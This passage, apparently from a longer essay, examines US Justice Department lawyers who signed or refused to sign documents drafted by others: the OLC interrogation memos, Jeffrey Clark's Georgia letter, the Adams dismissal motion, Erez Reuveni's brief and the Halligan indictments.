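Yoo himself signed the next memo, which advised the Pentagon on its own interrogations. He and the junior lawyer reused nearly all of the general August memo and added an argument that ordinary criminal laws against assault and maiming did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy fighters. The junior lawyer said that Bybee was ready to sign this memo too, but that Yoo talked him out of it because Bybee was about to become a federal judge. Bybee did not remember the reason. The Senate confirmed Bybee on 13 March 2003, and Yoo signed the next day. Philbin said the memo went out without his agreement.

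### Misconduct or poor judgment?

The Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by knowingly giving one-sided advice. In one of its examples, the general August memo credited "leading scholarly commentators" with the view that self-defence could justify methods that might violate the torture statute, but only one law review article supported this. Bybee noticed the plural while reviewing the 2003 memo and asked whether there was more than one such commentator. Yoo added a second citation, to an article that did not support the point.

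The ethics office judged Bybee's offence to be recklessness. It accepted that the head of OLC need not check every citation in a deputy's memo, but held that by signing, Bybee had taken on a duty to make sure the advice was thorough and candid. After Philbin's warnings, it found, he should have read the authorities himself or found other reviewers. It cleared Philbin, who had raised his concerns, had no final control over the text and had signed nothing.

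In *Classified Response to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of Professional Responsibility*, Bybee's lawyers, Mahoney and Johnson, argued that he acted in good faith, had no reason to question the memos, and would have been irresponsible to delay them for polishing during a national crisis. The last argument fits August 2002 better than March 2003, when, more than seven months later, OLC reissued most of the same analysis.

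The department did not adopt the findings. Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, ruled that it would not refer either man to the bar authorities that license lawyers. He was the official who heard challenges to the ethics office's findings, and he had several reasons:

- The ethics office's own rules allow a misconduct finding only if a lawyer broke a known and unambiguous duty. It had pieced together the duty in this case partly from two statements of good OLC practice, written in December 2004 and May 2005, after both men had left.
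- It had changed its account of the duty from one draft of its report to the next.
- The lawyers were working within a year of the September 11 attacks and could consult very few people.
- Bybee had relied on Yoo and Philbin, whose abilities colleagues rated highly, and nothing suggested that he had signed to please the client.

He called Yoo's case "a close question". He decided that Yoo's views on presidential power were extreme but sincere, and that Yoo had not intentionally given advice he knew to be wrong. He still found that both men had shown poor judgment, because they overstated how certain their conclusions were and gave too little space to counterarguments. The legal commentary *Justice Department will not punish Yoo* (2010) pointed out that this was far from a finding that they had behaved well.

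Margolis's objection about the standards was strong, since a lawyer can't break a rule that nobody has written yet. It is weaker against the finding about the scholars, because exaggerating how many people hold a view would mislead a client under any standard. The disagreement over Bybee is about how far a signer may rely on colleagues. Rule 11 would not have let him leave the checking to them, but he was not filing anything in court, and Margolis treated his reliance on Yoo and Philbin as evidence of good faith.

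### The 2003 memo

The surveillance dispute led Goldsmith to the 2003 memo. After finding Yoo's opinions on the NSA programme faulty, he asked Philbin for any other OLC opinions that might have similar problems, and Philbin gave him this one. Goldsmith read it in December 2003 and thought it "deeply flawed". He later described it to colleagues as a "blank check", because its reasoning was so broad that the Pentagon could use it to approve new techniques without asking the Justice Department.

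Both men responsible for the memo had left the Justice Department by then, but it stayed binding until OLC withdrew it. Philbin had already tried informally to limit its use. In mid-2003 he told a former OLC lawyer who had moved to the Pentagon that the Pentagon should not rely on the memo for anything beyond 24 techniques it had already approved. William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, later told Goldsmith that he had heard nothing about this warning.

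In late December Goldsmith called Haynes. He said the Pentagon could no longer rely on the memo and should adopt no new techniques without consulting OLC. It could keep using the uncontroversial techniques, but it had to ask OLC before using any that needed the defence secretary's personal approval. Goldsmith then put the memo aside to deal with the NSA programme.

He returned to it in early March 2004, when the Pentagon wanted to use one of the harsher techniques on a prisoner. This time he read the memo in detail and concluded that OLC would have to formally withdraw and replace it. On Saturday 13 March, three days after the confrontation in Ashcroft's hospital room, he and Philbin went to Comey's house to tell him. Comey thought both men, who were friends of Yoo's, seemed embarrassed by the "sloppy" work. Ashcroft agreed that OLC should correct the errors.

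Bradbury, then Goldsmith's principal deputy, set out the errors in footnotes to drafts of the replacement. According to the Office of Professional Responsibility, the draft of 15 June called the memo "flawed in so many important respects that it must be withdrawn". The drafts made these criticisms among others:

- Yoo had claimed that Congress could not regulate wartime interrogation at all, although the constitution gives Congress power to punish offences against the law of nations. As with the surveillance opinions, he had not dealt with *Youngstown*.
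- He had said that the torture statute did not apply to the military in wartime. An OLC opinion that Bybee signed in March 2002 had said that it did.
- Comparing torture to organ failure was misleading, because an interrogator can inflict severe pain without endangering any organ.
- He had made sweeping claims about defences to crimes without considering the facts of any particular case.

Goldsmith later removed the footnotes. He told investigators that he still believed them but had decided that a replacement memo did not need to list the earlier memo's mistakes.

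OLC produced at least fifteen drafts of a replacement opinion between mid-May and mid-July 2004 but finished none, and the Pentagon eventually told OLC that it no longer needed one. Withdrawing an opinion without replacing it removes the legal protection it gave officials. Goldsmith, in a memoir that the Office of Professional Responsibility quotes, likened that protection to "an advance pardon". An interrogator who loses it may have to stop work or risk prosecution. The Pentagon could manage without a new opinion because it still had its 24 approved techniques. The CIA used harsher methods and depended more on OLC's advice.

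### The unsigned "Bullet Points"

The CIA also had an unsigned list of legal conclusions, known as the Bullet Points. CIA lawyers and the junior OLC lawyer put it together in the spring of 2003 for the CIA's inspector general, who was reviewing the interrogations. They concluded, with almost no analysis, that sixteen techniques were lawful. When Scott Muller, the CIA's general counsel, cited the list at a meeting, Philbin told him that the agency could not rely on it as an OLC opinion because it was unsigned, undated and not on OLC letterhead.

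On 2 March 2004 Muller wrote to ask Goldsmith to reaffirm the Bullet Points, the two August 2002 memos and a letter by Yoo. Three days later Gonzales asked Goldsmith for his letter about the surveillance opinions. Both clients were asking him to vouch for work done before he arrived.

Goldsmith called Yoo about the Bullet Points on 9 June. Yoo said they were at most a summary of existing opinions, and the junior lawyer could never have signed off on such broad conclusions. The next day Goldsmith told Muller that OLC would not reaffirm them. Muller protested, correctly, that OLC had helped write them and knew what they were for. He lost the argument because OLC had never issued them. Afterwards the agency seems to have sought written approval whenever it planned to use the harsher techniques.

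### The 2002 memo

The general memo of August 2002 stayed in effect until it became public. The Washington Post reported its contents on 8 June 2004 and put a copy on its website on 13 June. The White House asked Goldsmith whether he could reaffirm the memo's legal advice. He decided he couldn't, because the analysis was essentially the same as that in the memo he had already rejected.

Goldsmith told Ashcroft on 15 June that OLC should withdraw the memo. Ashcroft was "not happy about it", according to Goldsmith, but supported him. Goldsmith submitted his resignation on 16 June, and only later that week told the White House that he was withdrawing the memo. This order made him hard to overrule, because if the White House had insisted on keeping the memo, it would have looked as though the head of OLC had resigned in protest at a widely read document. Goldsmith recalled "enormous consternation"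 among officials who thought that the entire CIA programme was in jeopardy, but the White House did not resist. On 22 June Gonzales told reporters that some of the memo's discussion was irrelevant and unnecessary.

This was the closest Goldsmith came to refusing a signature. A client asked him to put his office's authority behind a text, and he declined. But the request came during a scandal, and public criticism might have forced him to withdraw the memo even if nobody had asked him to reaffirm it. He had also known for three months that the CIA wanted the memo reaffirmed, but until the leak he had concentrated on the Pentagon's memo.

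The 2003 memo is a clearer case of a new office-holder repudiating a predecessor's work. Goldsmith looked for it himself and warned the Pentagon not to rely on it before anyone wanted his endorsement. The Pentagon's request in March made him read it more carefully, much as Gonzales's request that month made him check the surveillance opinions.

Comey could withhold his certification of the NSA programme by not signing, but the interrogation memos would stay in force unless Goldsmith withdrew them. That may be why he needed several prompts over six months.

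Goldsmith also objected to less than Comey did. He never withdrew the classified memo approving the ten techniques. He found it "deeply strange" that OLC had issued this narrow, cautious memo on the same day as the sweeping general one. But on 27 May, after reading the CIA inspector general's report, he advised the agency to suspend waterboarding because interrogators appeared to have gone beyond what the memo described. He told it to use the other nine techniques within the memo's limits.

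### What did the replacements change?

Daniel Levin, an adviser to Ashcroft, took over OLC when Goldsmith left in July 2004. He recalled that his first reaction to the general August memo was "this is insane, who wrote this?" Yet on 6 August 2004 he signed a letter telling the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a particular prisoner. He called the legality of doing so "a close and difficult question" and set conditions, including a doctor and a psychologist at every session and no more than twenty minutes of waterboarding a day.

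Levin asked how the techniques worked because he had to approve them himself. He learned that the CIA kept prisoners awake by shackling them upright, naked except for a diaper, with their hands chained to the ceiling. He was surprised that nobody at OLC had asked about this before, since the office had approved sleep deprivation two years earlier.

Levin signed a public replacement for the general memo on 30 December 2004. Almost everyone at OLC reviewed it, as did the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon. Levin dropped the sections on presidential power and defences, corrected the section on intent, and rejected the comparison of severe pain with organ failure. Philbin, who had helped Goldsmith withdraw the old memo, was the only reviewer Levin remembered defending its account of severe pain.

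The new reasoning did not lead OLC to ban waterboarding or sleep deprivation. Every draft the Office of Professional Responsibility found of Levin's replacement for the classified memo treated the techniques as lawful. Bradbury, who succeeded him in February 2005, completed the replacement on 10 May with an opinion that approved thirteen techniques. It kept nine of the original ten, including waterboarding, dropped only putting a prisoner in a box with insects, and added forced nudity, a restricted diet, dousing with water and a slap to the abdomen. Bradbury wrote that his opinion confirmed the conclusion of the 2002 memo it replaced.

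The safeguards did change. Bradbury examined the shackling and diapering that the 2002 memo had ignored, and he relied on new limits on how often interrogators could use the waterboard. The withdrawal also achieved what Goldsmith had wanted. OLC no longer claimed that the President could set the torture statute aside, so officials could not use that claim to justify methods OLC had never considered.

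A second opinion of 10 May approved using the techniques in combination. Philbin said he could not agree with it, and Comey, who had accepted the first opinion, asked Gonzales, by then Attorney General, to delay the second. Comey thought it irresponsible to approve combinations without a particular prisoner in mind. Gonzales said he was under great pressure from the Vice President to complete both opinions. Comey also worried that Bradbury would be susceptible to such pressure, because he was running OLC temporarily and wanted the permanent job. Bradbury signed without making the changes Comey had asked for.

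The CIA also asked whether its techniques would count as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, a lower threshold than torture. Levin thought it would be "very, very hard" to say they did not, but he left OLC before he had to answer. On 30 May 2005 Bradbury signed an opinion concluding that none of the thirteen techniques crossed that threshold.

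## Do officials refuse to sign papers that others drafted?

Some do. In three Justice Department disputes since 2020, senior lawyers refused to sign a letter, a motion and a court brief whose contents came from someone else. Each time, the lawyers who refused knew the facts at least as well as the people asking them to sign. The minister with the bus-route letter had less information, and so had little reason to object.

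### Jeffrey Clark's letter to Georgia

By late December 2020, Attorney General William Barr had announced that the Justice Department had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the presidential election. Georgia's governor had certified the state's electors for Joe Biden, and Barr had since resigned. On 28 December Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the department's Civil Division, emailed a draft letter to Acting Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen and Richard Donoghue, who was doing the deputy attorney general's job.

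The fullest account of what followed is the *Report and Recommendation of the Board on Professional Responsibility* (2025), from a D.C. body that reviews disciplinary cases against lawyers. Clark's draft urged Georgia's legislature to meet in special session, determine who had won the most legal votes and, if necessary, appoint electors itself. He planned similar letters to other states. He ended the draft with signature blocks for Rosen, Donoghue and himself.

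The letter had no legal force, so Georgia's legislators would have acted on it only if they believed its central claim, that the department had found "significant concerns that may have impacted the outcome" in several states, including Georgia. Anyone who had seen the reports from the department's own investigators could check that claim against them.

Donoghue received daily reports on the fraud investigations from prosecutors around the country and briefed Rosen every morning. Clark had played no part in the investigations and relied on news articles, internet posts and affidavits from private lawsuits. The investigators had found some fraud, but not enough to change the result in any state. They hadn't fully investigated every complaint, including one about whether election workers in Fulton County had verified the signatures on absentee ballots, so Clark could reasonably have asked for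 more investigation. But he wrote in his letter that the department had already identified the concerns.

Donoghue replied a little over an hour later that there was "no chance" he would sign the letter "or anything remotely like this". He said he knew of nothing to support its central claim. He also did not think the department should be telling a state legislature how to choose its electors, an objection that would have applied even if the claim had been true.

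The three men met that evening. Donoghue asked Clark where his information came from, and Clark said it was all over the news and the internet. One of his theories was that somebody had altered votes through smart thermostats. Rosen told him the letter did not match what the department knew, and over the next few days gave him ways to check. Clark received the classified briefing he had asked for, which reported no evidence of tampering with ballots or data. Rosen also gave him the mobile number of the federal prosecutor in Atlanta who had investigated the main Georgia allegation. Clark never called the prosecutor, but he did call a bail bondsman who had been looking into ballot shredding.

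President Trump had asked Rosen and Donoghue for something similar the day before Clark sent his draft. When Rosen told him that the department could not simply change the outcome of the election, Trump replied that he didn't expect it to. He wanted them to "just say the election was corrupt and leave the rest to me" and to Republican congressmen. Like Clark, he was asking the department to vouch for a conclusion its investigators had not reached.

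On 2 January Clark told Rosen and Donoghue that Trump had offered him Rosen's job. He said he had promised an answer by Monday, but that they could avoid the change by signing the letter. They refused again, and Rosen went further than withholding their signatures, saying the letter would never be approved while they were in charge. The letter was on department letterhead and used "we" to make its claim, so it would have committed the department even if only Clark had signed it.

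Trump settled the matter at a meeting in the Oval Office the next evening. Everyone there except Clark opposed the letter and his promotion. According to PBS's *Senate report details Trump’s effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*, the White House Counsel, Pat Cipollone, called the letter a "murder-suicide pact". Trump asked what he had to lose by giving Clark a chance. Donoghue told him that every assistant attorney general would resign. Cipollone said he would resign too, as did his deputy, Patrick Philbin, who had advised Comey's side in 2004. After two and a half hours, Trump decided that appointing Clark was not worth "the breakage".

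Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee later said that the country had been a "half-step" from a constitutional crisis. Republican staff stressed in their *Minority Staff Report* (2021) that Trump had twice rejected sending the letter, and that Clark had told Rosen the ideas in it were his own. Both accounts can be right, since Trump turned the letter down only after his advisers had told him how many officials would resign. As in 2004, the refusal to sign did not settle the matter until there was a threat of resignations.

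Clark has since faced disciplinary proceedings over the letter, which was never sent. A hearing committee found that he had attempted to make a recklessly false statement and recommended a two-year suspension. In July 2025, the disciplinary board found that he had attempted an intentional falsehood, because he kept pressing for the letter after Rosen and Donoghue had told him that the department had not made the finding that the letter claimed. The board accepted that he was sincerely worried about the election, and Philbin had testified that Clark was "100 percent sincere". A majority of the board recommended disbarment, while two members preferred a three-year suspension. The board's recommendation is not a final order.

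Clark (2026), in *Combined Responses of Jeffrey Bossert Clark, Witness, to Questions for the Record*, denied any misconduct and attributed the controversy to his disagreement with Rosen and Donoghue. He declined to describe his conversations with Trump, citing executive privilege and three other privileges. He added that Trump had pardoned him and that a criminal case against him in Georgia had been dismissed. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) sued the disciplinary officials, arguing that they were punishing him for trying to persuade his superiors to issue a draft. The suit and the bar case were still pending that July, when about eighty legal ethics scholars and practitioners filed a brief supporting the officials, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Amicus brief in United States v. Fox* (2026).

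The department has a point that officials need to be able to circulate bad drafts, and that a draft superiors reject deceives nobody. If Clark had dropped the letter on the evening of 28 December, it would be hard to call it an attempted lie. The board's case is plausible because he persisted, but the board acknowledged that it could find no earlier disciplinary case with comparable facts.

### The motion to dismiss the Adams case

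In September 2024 a federal grand jury in Manhattan indicted New York's mayor, Eric Adams, on five counts, including bribery and soliciting campaign contributions from foreigners. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting Deputy Attorney General in the new Trump administration, ordered Danielle Sassoon, the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, to have the case dismissed. Federal prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, so someone had to sign a motion and be ready to defend it in court.

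In *United States of America v. Eric Adams*, Judge Dale Ho (2025) set out the exchange of letters that followed. Bove wrote that he had reached his decision "without assessing the strength of the evidence". He wanted the case dismissed because he thought the timing of the charges, and public statements by Sassoon's predecessor Damian Williams, had created an appearance of impropriety and interfered with the 2025 mayoral election. He also thought the case was keeping Adams from helping to enforce immigration law and fight violent crime. The dismissal would be "without prejudice", so the government could bring the charges again, and Bove's memo provided for a review of the case after the election.

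Bove had supplied both the decision and the reasons, so Sassoon would have been signing his argument even if her own staff had typed it. She knew the case well enough to judge that argument. In a nine-page letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi on 12 February, she wrote that the investigation had begun before Williams took office, and that career prosecutors had recommended or approved the charges. The indictment came nine months before the mayoral primary, timing that department policy allowed. Her office was also preparing a new indictment alleging that Adams had destroyed evidence and told others to do the same.

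Sassoon told Bondi that she could not "credibly represent the Government before the courts" if she sought dismissal on that record. She was objecting to making the argument herself, but she also thought the dismissal was wrong whoever asked for it. She wrote that at a meeting on 31 January, Adams's lawyers had repeatedly urged "what amounted to a quid pro quo", in which he would help with immigration enforcement only if the charges were dismissed. She asked Bondi to reconsider and offered to resign if Bondi would not.

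Adams and his lawyers denied offering any trade, and Adams later swore in court that nobody had promised him anything else in return for consenting to the motion. Bove had written in his memo that the government was not offering to dismiss the case in exchange for help with immigration.

Bove accepted Sassoon's resignation the next day, put two of the case's prosecutors on leave and moved the case to the department's headquarters in Washington. Hagan Scotten, who had worked on the prosecution, resigned around 14 February. He told Bove that the first reason was "so weak as to be transparently pretextual" and that the second was worse, because the government would be using criminal charges to make an elected official support its policies.

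The search for a signer then moved to the Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corrupt officials. Ho took this part from press reports attached to a brief by former federal judges. Five lawyers who ran or worked in the section resigned on 13 February. The next day Bove reportedly gave those who remained an hour to decide among themselves who would file the motion. One of them agreed under pressure and, Reuters reported, did so to save colleagues. The motion went to court that evening with the names of Bove, Antoinette Bacon (a supervisor in the Criminal Division) and Edward Sullivan (a senior lawyer in the Public Integrity Section).

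Sullivan was evidently the volunteer. If the press account is right, he signed for his colleagues' sake, so his signature is poor evidence of what he thought of the motion.

The motion also limited what Sullivan and Bacon were vouching for by attributing the decision to Bove throughout. According to the motion, Bove had "determined" that dismissal was necessary, had "concluded" that the prosecution threatened public safety, and had based his view of the election problem partly on Williams's website and an op-ed. A statement that Bove reached a conclusion is true even if the conclusion is baseless. Bacon and Sullivan were still asking the court to act on it, but they did not have to claim Bove's reasons as their own. Bove did claim them, and he argued the motion in person five days later, putting his name to his own decision more openly than most senior officials do.

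On 2 April Ho dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government could never bring the charges in the indictment again. He found no objective evidence for the first reason and called it "not just thin, but pretextual", much as Scotten had. He wrote of the second that "everything here smacks of a bargain". But he saw no way to keep the prosecution going. A judge can refuse to let a single prosecutor drop a case for bad reasons, because the department can assign somebody else, but cannot make the department itself prosecute. Sassoon and Scotten had therefore failed to save the case, though Ho's ruling meant that the government could no longer hold the charges over Adams.

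### Erez Reuveni and the Abrego Garcia brief

The Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni after he refused to sign an appeal brief. He had become acting deputy director of its Office of Immigration Litigation two weeks earlier, in March 2025, after nearly fifteen years at the department defending the immigration policies of the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations.

His version is in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), a letter from his lawyers to Congress and two federal watchdogs. It is a formal but unsworn allegation of wrongdoing, written by advocates who were also fighting his dismissal. He later backed parts of it with e-mails and texts.

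The case concerned Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Maryland resident whom the government had flown to a prison in El Salvador on 15 March. In 2019, an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to that country. An immigration official admitted in a written declaration that the removal was an "administrative error", and called him only a "purported" member of the gang MS-13. Reuveni signed a brief on 31 March that relied on this declaration. He argued that the court had no jurisdiction but didn't dispute that the removal was a mistake, and he repeated the admission at a hearing on 4 April.

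Minutes after the hearing, Reuveni's superior, Drew Ensign, e-mailed to tell him to call. On the call, Ensign asked why he had not argued that Abrego Garcia was a terrorist and that this cancelled his protection from removal. A few minutes later Ensign rang back with similar questions and said the White House had prompted them. Reuveni told him that the government's earlier briefs had not made that argument, that the record contained no evidence for it, and that the law did not work that way. To withdraw the protection, the government would have had to reopen the immigration case and prove its claim there.

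The appeal brief then went through several versions in about twelve hours:

1. On Friday afternoon Yaakov Roth, the acting head of the Civil Division, circulated an outline. Reuveni expected his name to be on the finished brief, so he repeated his objections and added that the government could not raise the argument for the first time on appeal.
2. That evening he received a full draft with the same arguments in it, and objected again.
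3. Later that night a new draft arrived. The arguments were still there, in a different section.
4. He wrote to August Flentje, his immediate supervisor, that he could not sign.
5. At about 1:20 a.m. Flentje told him by phone that he should sign, and that he had taken on that responsibility when he accepted the deputy's job. Reuveni answered, "I didn't sign up to lie."
6. Someone else signed, and the department filed the brief at 1:41 a.m.

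Less than seven hours later the department put Reuveni on leave. Its letter, signed by Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, accused him of failing to follow a directive, failing to "zealously advocate" for the United States, and harming his client. Bondi said publicly that she required every department lawyer to advocate zealously and that those who didn't would "face consequences". Trump said Reuveni should not have called the removal a mistake, and presidential adviser Stephen Miller called him a "saboteur".

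These statements make it hard to say what Reuveni was fired for. Trump was complaining about the hearing, not the unsigned brief, and Blanche's letter could cover both. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni’s Whistleblower Disclosure* includes a third explanation from Flentje, who texted Reuveni that he saw a "through line" from a March meeting with Bove about whether to obey court orders.

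The complaint about the hearing is weak, since Reuveni had repeated what the government's own witness had put in writing. The complaint about the brief is more debatable. Lawyers may argue for a new reading of the law, and his superiors may have believed that membership in a terrorist group should cancel the protection, but they could not make up for the missing evidence with a legal argument.

Reuveni had not always held out. A week earlier he was overseeing a case about people the government wanted to deport to countries not named in their removal orders. On 28 March a judge temporarily barred such deportations nationwide unless the person first got notice and a chance to claim protection from torture. The department drafted an emergency request to suspend the order, complaining that the order reached far beyond the three people who had sued. Meanwhile the Department of Homeland Security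 seemed to be treating the order as covering only those three.

Reuveni thought the government could not tell one court that the order applied to everybody while deporting people as if it didn't. At 12:42 a.m. on 29 March he stopped the filing. Senior officials soon asked him to call, and told him the White House wanted the brief filed. He asked two of them whether they agreed that the order applied nationwide. "Yeah, sure," said James Percival, a Homeland Security adviser. "Yeah, buddy," said Henry Whitaker, an adviser to Bondi. Reuveni was still worried, but he told his staff to file it.

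He learned later that day that Homeland Security had never sent its officers instructions on the order. Over the weekend the government flew seventeen people from Texas to Guantanamo and on to El Salvador. He had also let through a footnote, at another official's insistence, that described the order's practical effects as "ambiguous". The footnote puzzled him at the time, but he later decided that it was meant to give the department's leaders cover for ignoring the order.

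The documents he supplied show that he held the brief back because he lacked confirmation. The confirmation came by telephone, so the evidence for it is mainly his own account. If that account is accurate, he had much the same doubts on both nights. On 29 March two officials gave him an answer he could rely on, even if it was weak. On 5 April nobody offered him any evidence about Abrego Garcia, and he had already told a court what the record showed.

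### Drafting and signing

Reuveni's superiors seem to have treated his objection as an editing problem. Moving a disputed passage to a less prominent place may satisfy a drafter who worries about emphasis, but it doesn't help someone who has to sign the whole brief. Under the rules for court papers in civil cases, such as Rule 11, the signer vouches for a claim wherever it appears.

Reuveni also comes closest to being an official who objects mainly to making an assertion himself. On the night of 15 March, after a judge told the government to bring back a group of Venezuelans it was deporting, Ensign told Reuveni that Bove would sign a notice explaining to the court why the government had not disobeyed. Reuveni thought the explanation was wrong, but his lawyers write that the plan "somewhat lessened his concerns" because he and his staff would not have to defend the explanation. His concerns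 returned when Bove decided not to sign.

This was only part of his motive. He spent three weeks pressing the agencies to obey the courts, even when there was nothing for him to sign and his superiors had told him to stop asking.

Rosen, Donoghue and Sassoon objected to the act itself and would not have been content with another signer. Rosen and Donoghue fought to stop Clark from sending the letter under anyone's name, and Sassoon asked Bondi to call off the dismissal. Being asked to sign gave them an occasion to object and some power to obstruct. Unlike Goldsmith with the surveillance opinions, they did not need the request to discover the facts; Donoghue, for example, could answer Clark in little more than an hour.

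The cases show why the drafter needed the signer. Clark had a full draft of his letter by 28 December, but he could not use it unless he got Rosen's agreement or replaced him.

### Should elected leaders decide?

Bove made the main argument against refusals in his reply to Sassoon. He wrote that she had lost sight of her oath by claiming a right to read the Constitution in ways that contradicted the policies of "a democratically elected President" and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. Voters choose the president, who chooses the people who run the department. If a prosecutor can block their decisions by withholding a signature, an unelected official is setting policy.

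Lawyers also often sign papers they disagree with. Clark told the Senate that he had defended Clinton and Obama administration decisions he personally opposed, and Reuveni could have said something similar about the presidents he served. A department whose lawyers signed only what they believed in would soon have trouble defending anything. Flentje relied on this reasoning when he told Reuveni that signing was part of the job.

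The argument is strongest in the Adams case. Whether to prosecute is discretionary, and Ho himself wrote that the Constitution leaves that decision to a branch that answers to the people. But Sassoon did not stop her superiors from deciding. She offered to resign, and Bove's motion reached the court two days after her letter. A prosecutor who refuses and leaves makes a decision more embarrassing and may also delay it, but the people entitled to make it still can.

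A coordinated threat to resign is closer to a veto, and Rosen's colleagues made such a threat. Trump could still have appointed Clark if he was willing to lose them. The democratic argument is also awkward to make on Clark's behalf, since he wanted a state legislature to consider overriding a certified popular vote.

Winning an election doesn't give a leader authority over facts. When Trump talked of replacing the department's leadership, Donoghue told him that he should have the leaders he wanted, but replacing them wouldn't change anything because the department could act only on facts and evidence. A president can order a case dropped or an appeal filed, but his order can't make it true that investigators found significant concerns in Georgia, nor can it put evidence about Abrego Garcia into a court record.

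Legal judgments are still difficult, because a subordinate may be sure that an argument is hopeless while a superior may honestly think it worth trying. The subordinate shouldn't make the final decision. A fair solution is for the superior to sign, as Bove did in the Adams case, so that the person who believes in the argument is accountable for it.

### The people who signed

Three well-documented refusals are very weak evidence of how often officials refuse, because refusals produce letters, resignations and lawsuits, while officials who sign despite doubts usually leave no record of those doubts. Reuveni's decision to let the brief through on 29 March became public only because he refused to sign another a week later and lost his job.

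A 2026 case came to light in a similar way. Sheri Mecklenburg, a federal prosecutor in Chicago, led the grand jury proceedings that produced felony charges against six people who had protested outside an immigration facility. The case collapsed amid allegations that she and others had mishandled the grand jury. In September she resigned in an angry letter, quoted in CBS News' *Prosecutor Sheri Mecklenburg resigns from DOJ in fiery letter*, telling her boss, Andrew Boutros, that he had "personally directed" the felony prosecution over her objection that the case suited lesser charges.

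The department denies the prosecutor's claims, according to The New Republic's *DOJ Prosecutor Quits, Says She Was Given Orders on “Broadview Six”*. She had a motive to shift the blame, because Boutros had publicly acknowledged misconduct and announced a review of her other cases. But if she is telling the truth, she carried out a decision she thought was mistaken and said nothing in public until the department turned against her.

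Other prosecutors have objected earlier, before there was anything to sign. Boston 25 News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas*, a September 2026 article on an investigation of Trump's adversaries, reported that the department removed Maria Medetis Long, a career national security prosecutor, from the team after she raised concerns. A supervisor who replaces doubters that early may never have to ask them to sign anything.

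Mecklenburg's letter also suggests why many people comply. She wrote that Boutros had threatened to fire her if she tried to rebut the allegations, and that she was retiring under protest because she would lose the health benefits she had earned over decades in government if she were fired.

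## When an official refuses, can someone else sign?

Usually someone else can sign, because the law lets many people give most official signatures. Alberto Gonzales certified the NSA programme in 2004 when the Justice Department would not, and in 2025 the department found signers for the Adams motion within two days of Sassoon's letter. Governments have also got round refusals when only one office-holder may sign, but this is harder.

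### The Comey and James indictments

Any "attorney for the government" may sign a federal indictment. The term covers the Attorney General, the U.S. attorneys who run the local offices, their authorized assistants, and any other lawyer with legal authority to prosecute. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecutor's evidence in private, must also vote for the charges.

In the autumn of 2025 the U.S. attorney's office for eastern Virginia charged two of President Trump's adversaries, and only one prosecutor signed the indictments. The defendants were Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and James Comey, who had refused to certify the NSA programme in 2004 and later ran the FBI. The federal district court's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Comey's case.

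Erik Siebert, the office's interim head, had reportedly told senior department officials that he doubted the charges were viable. On 19 September Trump told reporters that he wanted Siebert out, and Siebert resigned within hours. The next day Trump wrote that he had fired Siebert and that "we can't delay any longer". The deadline for charging Comey was 30 September. On 22 September Attorney General Pam Bondi appointed Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never prosecuted a case.

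Three days later Halligan presented the Comey case to a grand jury by herself. The jurors rejected one of her three proposed charges and approved the other two, for making false statements to Congress and obstructing a congressional proceeding. She was the only prosecutor who signed the indictment. A few weeks later she also presented and signed the James indictment alone.

Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report* says that career prosecutors had opposed charging the pair. The court's opinion records that no other prosecutor took part in the Comey presentation, but not whether Halligan asked anyone to. Some may have refused, or she may not have asked because she expected them to refuse.

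### Why the indictments failed

Comey and James argued that Halligan had no lawful authority to charge them. The Attorney General may appoint an interim U.S. attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. Those judges had an interest in the outcome, so Cameron McGowan Currie, a judge from South Carolina, heard the challenge. She ruled on 24 November 2025 that the 120 days had expired during Siebert's tenure, so Bondi could not appoint Halligan. She dismissed both indictments but left the government free to seek new ones.

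Courts elsewhere had found similar defects in the appointments of acting U.S. attorneys without throwing out the cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* (2025) explains the difference. In Nevada and central California, the unlawfully serving officials joined the cases later and had not signed the indictments. In New Jersey, the official had signed but had played no part in the investigation or the grand jury proceedings. The judge decided her signature had done no harm and disregarded it.

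Currie accepted that courts often treat a bad signature on an indictment as a technical fault. But Halligan had also been the only prosecutor in the grand jury room, which was a larger problem. If a career prosecutor had presented the cases and signed the indictments with her, the indictments would probably have survived the flaw in her appointment. The career prosecutors' absence did not stop the indictments, but it left the government with no other prosecutor's work to rely on.

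### Bondi's attempt to ratify the signature

On 31 October, Bondi tried to fix the problem by making Halligan a "Special Attorney", retroactive to 22 September, and ratifying "her signature on the indictments". Ratifying an act means adopting what someone else has already done on one's behalf without authority.

In her first order, Bondi took responsibility for Halligan's presentation "based on my review of the grand jury proceedings". But she could not have read it in full, because the government did not yet have the complete transcript. Its copy left out what Halligan told the jurors before and after the only witness testified. The transcription service supplied the rest on 5 November, after Currie had demanded it. Currie raised this at a hearing on 13 November, and the next day the government filed a second ratification, in which Bondi said she had now reviewed the entire available record.

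Currie rejected both orders. A ratification works only if the person giving it could have authorized the act when it was done and could still authorize it when ratifying. Currie reasoned that Bondi could not have authorized Halligan's September presentation because Halligan was not a government attorney then. If Bondi could ratify it anyway, the department could send "any private citizen off the street" into a grand jury room and approve the result later. The time limit for charging Comey had also passed by 31 October.

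The department appealed, arguing in one brief that Bondi had at worst cited the wrong statute, since she could have made Halligan a special attorney from the start (Law & Crime, *DOJ refuses to take 'strong medicine,' slams 'paperwork mistake'*). In a later brief, it went further and argued that ratification made it as if Bondi had "obtained and signed the indictments herself" (Law & Crime, *Pam Bondi's time travel meant she 'obtained and signed' Comey, James indictments*).

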